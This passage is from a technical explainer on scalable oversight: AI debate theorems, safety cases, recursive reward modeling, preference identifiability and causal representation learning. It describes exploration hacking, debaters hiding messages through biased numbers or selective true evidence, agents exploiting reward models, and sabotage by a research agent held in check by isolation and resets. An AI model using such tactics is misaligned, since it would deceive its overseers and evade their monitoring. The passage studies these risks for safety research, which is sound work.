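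minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where Σ tᵢ over block B ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Bob then picks question i with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which ones are false, so Alice gains nothing from obfuscation.

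The table applies the formula to 99 papers, and to a program that works only if all 99 of its modules work.

| Alice's argument | Fewest false answers if her conclusion is wrong | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 modules work, so the program works | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |
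| This module fails, so the program doesn't work | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last two rows matter most for the code checker. An argument that a program is broken can rest on one fault, and Bob knows where that fault is. But an argument that the program works depends on every module, so it is as fragile as an argument of that size can be.

### The cost, and why no protocol can do much better

When the main answer is false, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ of following the error down at each level, where ρ is the sensitivity. After d levels, Alice loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this lower bound is only 1/64, but about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking every branch with 99 questions at each level would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgments. If ρ were 99 instead of 4, random checks would not reduce that number.

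This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it works whatever the other debater does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable, although they prove nothing about training.

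They also prove a matching lower bound. Take an argument tree in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two of the final questions are the same. If Bob and the judge together want to reach the right conclusion with an error rate of at most ε, the number of human judgments m that they need is at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 10%, that means at least 52 judgments. If Bob and the judge ask for fewer, then however they choose their questions, there is some set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion and that they will miss often enough to push their error rate above 10%.

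The bound treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters can ask for verdicts on particular questions but can't use knowledge of how people reach them. In other areas of complexity theory, protocols become much more powerful when they can use the inner workings of a computation. Li and colleagues doubt that such methods could apply to human judgment, because someone would have to be able to "read the code" behind it.

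Some claims about software, however, don't need human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A proof that one module meets its specification remains just as certain when the program has 98 other modules.

### What debate adds to the code checker's labels

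The reviewer approves code with a hidden bug, so Y = 0 and H = 1. Let H′ be the reviewer's verdict after a debate. Debate helps if H′ matches Y on code where H does not.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how this could work. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. Alice traces the function's steps and argues that the value is right. Bob disputes a step where the function calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The reviewer can check the version without understanding the rest of the code, and if Bob is right, H′ becomes 0.

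Other hidden bugs would give different results:

| What happens in the debate | Label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob traces the bug to a fact that the reviewer can check | Incorrect | Yes |
| Both models know there is a bug but can't find it, under the 2018 rules | Usually "correct" | Usually not |
| The same bug, with a limit on sensitivity | Incorrect, because Alice's argument is too fragile | Yes, but good code with an equally fragile defense also loses |
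| The dispute ends in a step that the reviewer misjudges | Correct | No |

Debate therefore exposes a hidden bug only if the debaters can break it down into steps that the reviewer judges correctly. In the last row, H′ is still 1, so training would penalize an honest checker, as Friedl and colleagues proved for any mistakes that a model can learn to predict. Debate changes the look-alike goal from "report what the reviewer would approve" to "report what the reviewer would approve after a debate". The new look-alike agrees with the truth more often, but it still differs from the intended goal on some code.

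Code that looks odd but is correct raises the opposite problem, because Alice has to show that it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. This should work for bugs that would make many tests fail. It would help less with a flaw that only one rare input triggers, and attackers look for such flaws.

### Winning, learning and staying honest

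"Debate rewards honesty" can mean that honesty wins the game, that training produces models that play it well, or that the trained model stays honest on new questions. The theorems above concern only the first meaning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show for all three. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that work.

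Honesty wins in debate only if the human input is good and there is a solution to obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to an impractical process in which people judge every branch of every possible argument. Debate is a shortcut to the result of that process, so it can't be expected to correct errors that the full process would also make. Irving makes the same point by asking separately whether the full process is safe and whether debate training reproduces it. If people are systematically biased, the full process may be unsafe even if debate training reproduces it.

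Buhl and colleagues say that random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of their argument to establish. A debater might also define a word differently in two branches of an argument, and each branch could look sound because the judge sees only one. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some true answers, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to try next, may have no step-by-step argument to support them.

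Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer see any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. They were also unsure whether models that play almost perfectly would be almost honest.

Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, Bob might never mention a certain kind of bug, even though mentioning it would win him the debate. The developers would see training converge and might conclude that both models had learned to play well. To rule this out, they need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly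 falls, Bob probably had no strong objections left to discover. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to get such a guarantee and call this a major gap.

A model that has learned to be honest in training could still have a look-alike goal that leads it to lie elsewhere. Irving and colleagues state that they did not design debate to solve this problem. Buhl and colleagues address it by continuing to train the model while it is in use. The developers put every answer and action through debate and update the model at regular intervals, so new kinds of situations soon become part of its training.

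This works only if the stakes are low, meaning that a few bad actions between updates can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if the model chose it to do as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset, an average of 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage would take 20 bad actions to succeed. Then the expected number of bad actions is one, and sabotage is unlikely unless the bad actions tend to cluster. To make bad actions harder to coordinate, the developers would run the agent in an isolated data center and reset it after each task.

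The argument limits how often the model can act on a bad goal, but it doesn't identify the model's goal. That limit may be enough for research that people can check again before relying on it. It would not be enough for a code checker that approves pacemaker software, because a single hidden bug could kill someone. Buhl and colleagues agree that their argument fails when the stakes are high, and they don't consider it strong with current techniques even when the stakes are low.

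### What an honest debater can still choose

The theorems concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but a debater may have many honest ways to lead the judge there. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a model could do with that freedom. In its example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but she also wants people to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage. She can win with true evidence that she chose because it also points to poor maintenance.

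In the code checker example, suppose a program has four bugs, three in one module and one in another. Alice needs only one bug to prove that the program is broken. If she picks at random, she cites the first module 75% of the time. If she always cites the bug in the second, her verdict is just as correct, but people may blame the wrong team. The goals "give correct verdicts" and "give correct verdicts that make the second team look bad" earn the same reward, so debate can't distinguish between them.

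Holland and colleagues measure a related effect in a version of doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination. Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and Bob objects if her number is too far from his own estimate. She adds a small bias to every number, upward if a hidden fact is true and downward if it is false. In the least sensitive computations covered by their theorem, Bob objects to differences of 1/300 or more, so a bias below 1/2,400 changes Alice's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points compared with reporting exact numbers.

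The information she conveys about the hidden fact grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the bias. At a bias of 1/2,400, it takes millions of rounds before the theorem guarantees that she has revealed a substantial share of it. No person would read a debate that long, so the result is more useful as a proof that debaters can send hidden messages even when verdicts are accurate than as an estimate of how much a real debate would leak.

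Holland and colleagues partly close this gap by letting Bob object to an average bias over the last W rounds. Random errors tend to cancel over many rounds while a steady bias does not, so Bob can detect a bias about a tenth as large by checking 100 rounds together instead of one. The judge must do more work to settle these objections. In their analysis, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias is large enough for this check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. But the check only compares Alice's numbers with the correct ones, so it would not catch a code checker that reports real bugs but chooses which ones to mention.

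## The view that trained assistants can extend human evaluation step by step

In debate, the judge learns about an answer from two opponents. Recursive reward modeling gives the evaluator trained assistants instead. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

### How the recursion works

In ordinary reward modeling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behavior, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The user only has to judge results, so the agent may find solutions that the user would never have thought of.

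This stops working when the user can't judge the results. Leike and colleagues therefore repeat the process:

1. The user trains an agent, A₁, on a task whose results the user can judge alone.
2. A₁ helps the user evaluate a harder task, and the user trains a second agent, A₂, on that task.
3. A₂ helps the user train A₃, and so on.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read every draft in full to judge it, but assistants could help by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train an assistant for each by reward modeling.

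The proposal assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. For example, judging whether the code checker's answer of "correct" is right takes as much work as checking the code. They argue that asking for an explanation usually solves this, since an explanation is easier to check than to produce. The developers would then have to reward the checker for its explanations as well as its verdicts.

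### How it differs from debate

Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to logical formulas, as Irving and colleagues did for debate. Let φ(x) be true if the user approves of behavior x. Ordinary reward modeling looks for an x that makes φ(x) true, written ∃x φ(x). With one assistant, the formula becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

or "there is an x such that φ(x, y) is true for every y". Suppose x is a program and the assistant's job is to name its worst flaw, y. If the user still approves of the program after hearing its worst flaw, the user would approve of it after hearing any other. Further levels extend the formula as further rounds do in debate. The comparison is loose, because a real assistant may not find the worst flaw.

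The two schemes train the models differently, however. Debaters compete for a single verdict, whereas in recursive reward modeling the user also rewards the assistant for being helpful. The assistant can summarize data, solve part of the problem or interpret another agent's internal computation, and doesn't have to argue against an opponent. But no model is rewarded for exposing a misleading summary unless the user trains another assistant to do so. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank the two methods for agents in real use.

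### The argument by induction

Mathematicians often prove a statement for every whole number by proving it for 1 and then showing that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Leike and colleagues suggest an argument of the same form. The user can judge A₁'s task without help, so A₁ turns out aligned, meaning that it behaves as the user intends. If one agent is aligned, the user can rely on its help to judge the next agent's task, so the next agent turns out aligned too.

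The argument holds only if each round of reward modeling produces an aligned agent and errors don't build up from one round to the next. Leike and colleagues don't claim to have established either condition.

The first premise can fail even on simple tasks, because agents exploit mistakes in the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari video games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on its scores. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply. A user who keeps giving feedback during training can teach the reward model about such cases, but only the ones the user notices.

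Hubinger (2020) raises a broader doubt in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. With unlimited training, the scheme would approach a huge tree of people consulting models that other people trained with help from further models. Models that only imitated people would make only decisions a person might have made, but reward modeling trains them to get high scores, possibly in ways no person would think of. Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether a tree built this way would be aligned.

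### Whether errors grow or fade

Leike and colleagues also leave the second premise open. They ask whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether training can dampen them.

A simple calculation shows what this depends on. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment.) Suppose the user's own judgment adds a fresh error to 1% of evaluations at every level. From the second level on, the user relies on three assistants from the level below, and an error by any of them spoils the evaluation. In the worst case these errors never overlap, so the error rates add up:

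error at this level = 1% + 3 × (error at the level below).

The bound grows from 1% to 4%, 13% and 40%. At the fifth level it passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

Now suppose the user catches 80% of the assistants' errors. Only 20% get through, so the multiplier falls from 3 to 0.6, and the bound settles at 1% / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%, however many levels there are. In general, with n assistants and a fraction c of their errors caught, the bound settles only if

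n(1 − c) < 1.

The induction argument assumes that checking removes errors faster than delegation adds them. For this to hold, a user with three assistants must catch more than two-thirds of their errors, and a user with ten must catch more than 90%.

It also matters which errors the user catches. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) separates detectable errors from blind ones, which the checker always accepts. In its mathematical model, repeated correction eliminates the detectable errors but reduces the blind ones only as far as the corrections happen to generalize. Training on wrongly accepted answers adds more blind errors. Suppose that 80% of fresh errors are of a kind the user always catches in an assistant's work, and 20% are of a kind the user never catches.

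| Level | User catches no errors | User catches a random 80% | User always misses the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 13% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.2% | 8.8% |
| 5 | Over 100% | 2.3% | 25% |

A developer who measured the share of the first assistants' errors that the user caught would find 80% in both of the last two columns. The columns differ only later, as errors that the user can't see make up a growing share of the total.

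Adding more checkers might help. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) has several checkers vote on the result so far every few steps, applying an idea that John von Neumann developed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If the vote is wrong less often than the work it corrects, the overall error stays bounded however many steps there are. But voting does little if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that judging errors can carry over between different families of models, and argues that recursive evaluation needs evidence independent of both the model and its judge.

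Developers also have to decide how large each step should be. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a process in which trusted models oversee a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next. Each step is easier when it is smaller, but every extra step adds a risk because all of them must succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues found that several steps can beat one when an overseer has the advantage over an equally capable opponent, while a single step tends to be best when the opponent has the advantage. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, so it doesn't cover errors that pass from one level to the next.

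### An experiment with answers built from parts

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a related process in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. A small model solved easy problems, a fixed rule combined its answers into labels for harder problems, and the model trained on those labels before moving on to even harder ones. No person checked the answers, so the experiment resembles recursive reward modeling with very little supervision.

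In one task, the model had to find a route through a row of connected rooms. It started with single rooms, and the researchers added one room per round. Accuracy on single rooms at the start made a large difference twelve rounds later. A model that began at 99.4% reached an average accuracy of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

Combining correct answers to the parts could also give a wrong answer. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. The longest run in 01111 has four symbols, and the longest in 11200 has two. The rule keeps the longer one, so it gives four for the combined string, 0111111200, which contains a run of six. Filtering out such cases made the labels correct but left the model with no examples of runs that cross the boundary between parts. Its accuracy was close to zero when a run was three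 symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

Leike and colleagues anticipated this kind of failure, warning that if the user's assistants overlook some aspect of a result, the next agent may do anything with that aspect. For example, assistants that check each module of a program separately could miss a bug that occurs only when two modules run together. They suggest training one agent to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what the division leaves out.

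### What comparisons can identify

Even a single round of reward modeling raises the question of which reward function the user's feedback identifies. Users often give feedback by choosing the better of two results. The standard way to interpret these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

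Suppose a reviewer prefers program A to program B 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. According to the formula, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. The rewards could be 3, 2 and 0, or 103, 102 and 100, because comparisons identify rewards only up to a constant added to all of them.

The constant makes no difference when choosing among A, B and C, but it can matter if an agent decides when to stop working. Suppose an agent that edits code gets a reward of −1 for each extra step, so it finishes as soon as it can. If we add 2 to every reward, it gets +1 per step and never stops. When the user compares two ten-step stretches of work, both totals go up by 20, so the preference stays the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that such comparisons cannot distinguish the two reward functions, even though they lead to different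 behavior.

The comparisons must also connect all the items. If reviewers compare sorting programs only with other sorting programs, and web servers only with other web servers, each group's scores have their own unknown constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that this limits what a reward model can learn from separate kinds of tasks.

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. If people compare stretches of behavior of any length, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the data identify the reward for every step that can occur in the training environment. The data also identify the constant, because people can compare a single step with doing nothing. If people compare only complete episodes, some ambiguity remains, because moving reward from later steps to earlier ones can leave every preference unchanged.

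A reviewer who never makes a mistake provides less information than one who sometimes does. An error-free reviewer always prefers A to B, whether A is slightly or far better, so the choices show only the order of the options. Decisions that involve risk also require knowing how much better one option is than another. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. If the rewards are 10, 2 and 0, the gamble is better, although the order is the same. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the size of each difference from how often the reviewer is inconsistent, so the estimates depend heavily on the formula being right.

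### When a close vote hides a large difference

An even split between two programs could mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that reviewers rarely notice. Xing (2026) studies this problem in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice (the quantity that Bradley–Terry reads as a difference in reward) are

η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in reward that the reviewer would see after careful thought. β is the attention that the comparison receives, and η covers habits such as preferring a familiar format. The data show only the total. Xing proves that without further restrictions, any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities if η takes suitable values. More labels from the same reviewers don't remove this ambiguity.

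Differences in attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best program, B is second and C is worst. Reviewers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are much easier to see next to B. The majority prefers the better program in each pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A.

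Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores could fully account for the votes, and the mismatch was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The estimated excess mismatch was largest for questions about programming, where judging an answer may take more attention. But the votes came from many people and covered many kinds of questions, which could produce the same pattern without any lapses in attention.

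In recursive reward modeling, an assistant is therefore useful to the extent that it increases β on the comparisons that matter. It can do this by pointing to a hidden bug, but not just by helping the reviewer get through more comparisons.

### Who compares what

The choice of people and texts matters too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyze it in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* with methods that statisticians developed for medical trials. They treat a pair of texts as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. The goal is to predict what people would choose if they saw a pair that nobody has shown them. Three conditions are sufficient:

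- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person made about that pair.
- **No hidden confounding:** nothing unrecorded affects both which texts people see and which ones they prefer.
- **Overlap:** every combination of texts has some chance of appearing in the data.

Under these conditions, differences in reward are identifiable. No dataset could cover every combination of texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weaken the third condition. They instead require that a limited set of features capture everything that affects the reward, and that all combinations of those features be possible.

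Hidden confounding is likely when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts may ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model could then learn that specialized questions call for jargon, when the experts simply like it. If security engineers review mostly server code and hobbyists review mostly games, whether security matters less in games or only matters less to hobbyists can't be determined from the reviews. Assigning code to reviewers at random would remove this confounding.

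Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the overlap condition on a dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The two scores had a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset. They generated the preferences themselves, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and hid the scores from the reward model. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the model predicted 64.5% of preferences correctly on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. On pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem.

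In their second experiment, on confounding, some raters valued helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often each group saw prompts of the matching type. They compared a basic reward model, one with a separate output for each group, and one that also learned to discard information about which group a prompt came from. The table gives each model's accuracy on mismatched prompts, where guessing would score 50%.

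| Matching prompts in training | Basic model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs, group information discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

The better designs helped only when the training data contained some mismatched prompts. The researchers also told the models which group each rater belonged to, and developers often won't know this.

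Even if all the conditions hold, they identify only what the raters would prefer, which for the code checker is H, not Y. Random assignment and full overlap would give the developers a more accurate model of the reviewer, including the reviewer's mistakes.

### An assistant that is itself a look-alike

The same ambiguity can affect the assistants. Suppose the reviewer trains an assistant to explain whether code works, using only code that is plainly correct or plainly broken. An honest assistant and an evaluation simulator would both get full reward. The reviewer then uses the assistant to label harder code for the next model. The table shows the resulting labels, assuming the reviewer can follow an honest explanation.

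| Kind of code | True label | Reviewer alone | With an honest assistant | With an evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Plainly broken | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Hidden bug | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Odd but right | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

The simulator adds nothing to the reviewer's judgment but makes the reviewer more confident. It also passes the ambiguity on to the next level, because the developers don't know which of the last two columns their labels came from. If the labels came from the simulator, they count against "report Y" and favor another evaluation simulator.

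Adding levels can't fix this, because each new level takes its labels from the one below. The first level's data must therefore separate Y from H by including true labels for code that the reviewer would misjudge. The developers could plant bugs and reward the assistant for reporting them, whether or not the reviewer would have noticed them. They could also ask the assistant for an input that makes the program fail, then run the program on that input. The reward would then depend on what the program does, so an assistant that only repeats the reviewer's opinion would get less of it.

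This works better for hidden bugs than for code that looks odd but is correct, because failing to find a bad input doesn't prove that none exists. A separated first level also covers only the mistakes the reviewer makes alone. At the second level, the developers would need true labels for bugs that the reviewer misses even with the assistant's help.

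## When hidden variables can be recovered from data

Debate and recursive reward modeling change the verdicts people give. Interpretability-based oversight depends instead on finding something inside the network, such as the code checker's own estimate of whether a program is correct. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and each number may mix several such estimates. Causal representation learning studies when such mixtures can be separated.

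In the basic setup, hidden variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ), such as the shape and color of an object, produce an observation x, such as a photo, through an unknown function f:

x = f(z).

The learner sees many values of x and tries to recover z. As Moran and Aragam (2026) explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, this is harder than generating realistic new photos because two models can give every photo the same probability while having completely different hidden variables. To rule out the wrong ones, researchers must either restrict the model or collect data from several environments.

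### Why independent causes are not enough

Suppose the hidden variables are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. Suppose also that f is linear, so each observed number is a weighted sum of the hidden ones. Independent component analysis looks for weighted sums of the observations that are independent of one another. According to *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), this method recovers the hidden variables up to their order and scale, as long as at most one of them follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

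If f can be nonlinear, independence rules out very little. The statistician Georges Darmois found a construction in 1952 that shows why, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes it. Suppose a company records two numbers for each program: the hours spent writing it, and the total hours spent writing and testing it. The true hidden variables are writing time and testing time, which are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 hour. Darmois's construction produces a different pair:

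1. Take the total time as the first variable.
2. For the second, rank the program by writing time among all programs with the same total, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Among programs with a total of 0.8 hours, writing times are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so a program with 0.2 hours of writing and 0.6 hours of testing has a rank of 0.25. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the total, so rank and total are independent. Together they determine both recorded numbers, so the data fit "total and rank" exactly as well as "writing time and testing time".

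The construction works from any starting variable, so almost any function of the data could pass for one of the independent causes. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) also notes that if z₁ and z₂ are independent, so are h₁(z₁) and h₂(z₂) for any functions h₁ and h₂. This ambiguity usually matters less, because a distorted version of writing time still contains no information about testing time.

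### An observed variable that shifts the hidden ones

One way to rule out the false solutions is to observe an auxiliary variable u, such as the date, a class label or the environment. The hidden variables must be independent for each value of u,

p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) · … · pₙ(zₙ | u),

and f must stay the same throughout.

Suppose testing never takes more than 0.1 hours at a second company, while writing still takes anywhere from 0 to 1 hour. A program that took 0.8 hours in total must have taken at least 0.7 hours to write, so the first company's formula gives it a rank of at least 0.875. A program that took 0.05 hours in total can have any rank. Total and rank are no longer independent, but writing and testing time still are, so the second company's data rule out the false pair.

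Ruling out every false pair takes more environments. Suppose each environment can change a hidden variable's distribution in two ways, as when both the average and the spread of a Gaussian variable change. With n variables, there are 2n such quantities. A theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues requires 2n + 1 environments in which these quantities vary independently enough that their changes form a matrix of rank 2n. Any solution ẑ that fits the data then satisfies

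ẑ_π(i) = hᵢ(zᵢ),

where π is a reordering and each hᵢ is an invertible rescaling. The order and scale remain undetermined. Two hidden variables would need five environments.

This theorem does not apply to the code checker, because Y and H are not independent. In almost any environment, the reviewer is more likely to approve correct code than incorrect code.

### Intervening on one hidden variable at a time

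Causal representation learning also covers hidden variables that affect one another. In that case, the extra information often comes from interventions. A perfect intervention makes a variable's distribution independent of its causes, replacing p(zᵢ | causes of zᵢ) with some p̃(zᵢ). An imperfect or "soft" intervention changes how the causes affect the variable but does not remove their influence.

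*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general result for two hidden variables. The learner needs ordinary data plus one dataset from a perfect intervention on each variable, but doesn't have to know which intervention affected which variable. The function f must be smooth, invertible and the same in all three datasets. The theorem also assumes that the distributions before and after an intervention are not finely tuned to each other. Any solution that fits all three datasets then has the right causal graph and satisfies ẑ_π(i) = φᵢ(zᵢ), where π reorders the variables and φᵢ is an invertible rescaling. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventions could determine the order or scale.

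*Score-based CRL from Interventions*, by Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, compares results on recovering hidden variables. The table shows how many perfect interventions on each variable are enough to recover them when there can be more than two variables.

| How hidden variables affect one another | Function f | Interventions per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly, with Gaussian noise | Linear | 1 |
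| Linearly, with Gaussian noise | Any smooth, invertible function | 1 |
| Sufficiently nonlinearly | Linear | 1 |
| In any way | Any smooth, invertible function | 2 |

For the code checker, a perfect intervention on H would mean collecting programs whose appeal to the reviewer had nothing to do with whether they worked. The developers might flip a coin to decide whether to rewrite each program to look trustworthy or suspicious. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, doubt that such experiments are usually possible. It is unclear how anyone could change exactly one hidden variable before knowing what the hidden variables are, and even with that knowledge, removing the influence of a variable's causes may be infeasible.

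They therefore study soft interventions, and find that a variable may be recoverable only as a mixture with one of its causes when that cause also directly affects everything the variable affects. They prove that this ambiguity is basically unavoidable with soft interventions, however much data the learner has.

Jin and Syrgkanis don't discuss code, but their theorem applies to a simplified version of the running example in which Y and H are matters of degree, they are the only hidden variables, and Y affects H but H doesn't affect Y. Y is then recoverable up to scale, but H is recoverable only as some mixture aH + bY. If all the relations are linear and the noise terms have different, non-Gaussian distributions, two environments are enough, as long as Y affects H more strongly in one than in the other. The direction of the effect would also show which variable was Y. However, real code has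 many more than two hidden variables, and the linear theorem needs at least as many environments as hidden variables.

### Pairs that share a hidden variable

The learner may also have pairs of observations that agree on some hidden variables and differ on others, such as two photos of one object from different angles. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, state a general theorem that covers this case. Let z_A be the block of variables that both members of a pair share. The learner trains two encoders, functions that turn observations into estimates of hidden variables. Some of their outputs must agree across each pair and preserve all the information about z_A. Those outputs then satisfy

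ẑ_A = h(z_A)

for some smooth, invertible function h. This separates the shared block from everything else, but variables within the block can still be mixed together in any invertible way. The variables outside the block are not identifiable in general. They can be if they are independent of the block and the encoder loses no information.

Software tools can rename variables and rearrange code without changing what it does, so the original program and the rewritten one would share Y. If the rewriting often changed the reviewer's verdict, H would fall outside the shared block. But the block would also include the programming task, the algorithm and everything else the tool left unchanged, and the theorem allows Y to be mixed with all of them. To isolate Y, the developers would need pairs of programs that shared only whether they were correct, or several kinds of pairs whose shared blocks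 overlapped only in Y.

Yao and colleagues show that 30 earlier theorems are special cases of theirs. In each, the learner knows that some property ι of the hidden variables is the same across a group of observations:

ι(z_A) = ι(z̃_A).

For paired photos, the property is the value of the shared variables. For interventions, it can be the distribution of the variables that the intervention left alone. Invariant risk minimization uses the same principle.

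The invariance doesn't need a causal explanation. To show this, Yao and colleagues invented the "nintervention", which changes one variable's distribution and cuts its links to both its causes and its effects. A nintervention would make no sense as a real experiment, but it leaves the other variables' distributions unchanged, and they argue that methods for interventional data use only this property.

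They also tested the principle on videos of ants, to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. A penalty discouraged the model from making larger errors on some videos than on others. When some videos had no labels, a moderate penalty reduced the average bias in the estimated effect from 100% to 20% of the true effect. Very strong penalties made the predictions worse.

The learner generally has to know in advance which observations share the invariant property. In the code example, someone must know that the rewriting tool preserves correctness, and this information about Y doesn't come from the reviewer.

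### Assuming that most connections are absent

Sparsity, the assumption that each observed feature depends on only a few hidden variables, can help even with a single dataset. Moran and Aragam explain this with a linear model, x = Bz + noise, where the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian with the same spread. For any rotation matrix P,

Bz = (BP)(Pᵀz),

and the rotated variables Pᵀz have the same distribution as z. The data therefore can't distinguish z from any rotation of it.

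Suppose each hidden variable has at least two "anchor" features that depend on it alone. In the code example, two test results might depend only on Y, while comments and formatting depend only on H. The matrix B then has a 1 and a 0 in each of those four rows. Rotating the variables by 45 degrees would give all four features a weight of about 0.71, positive or negative, on both variables. The only rotations that preserve the zeros are those that reorder the variables or reverse their signs, so only order and sign remain undetermined.

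The rotated model fits the data exactly as well as the sparse one, so preferring the sparse model is an inductive assumption. This preference leads to the right variables only if the real connections are sparse.

### Recovering only a few concepts

A photo or a program may have thousands of hidden variables when a researcher cares about only a few. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, prove that the data requirements can depend on the smaller number. They define a basic concept as a direction a in the space of hidden variables. The value of the concept for an observation x is

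⟨a, z⟩ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …, where z = f⁻¹(x).

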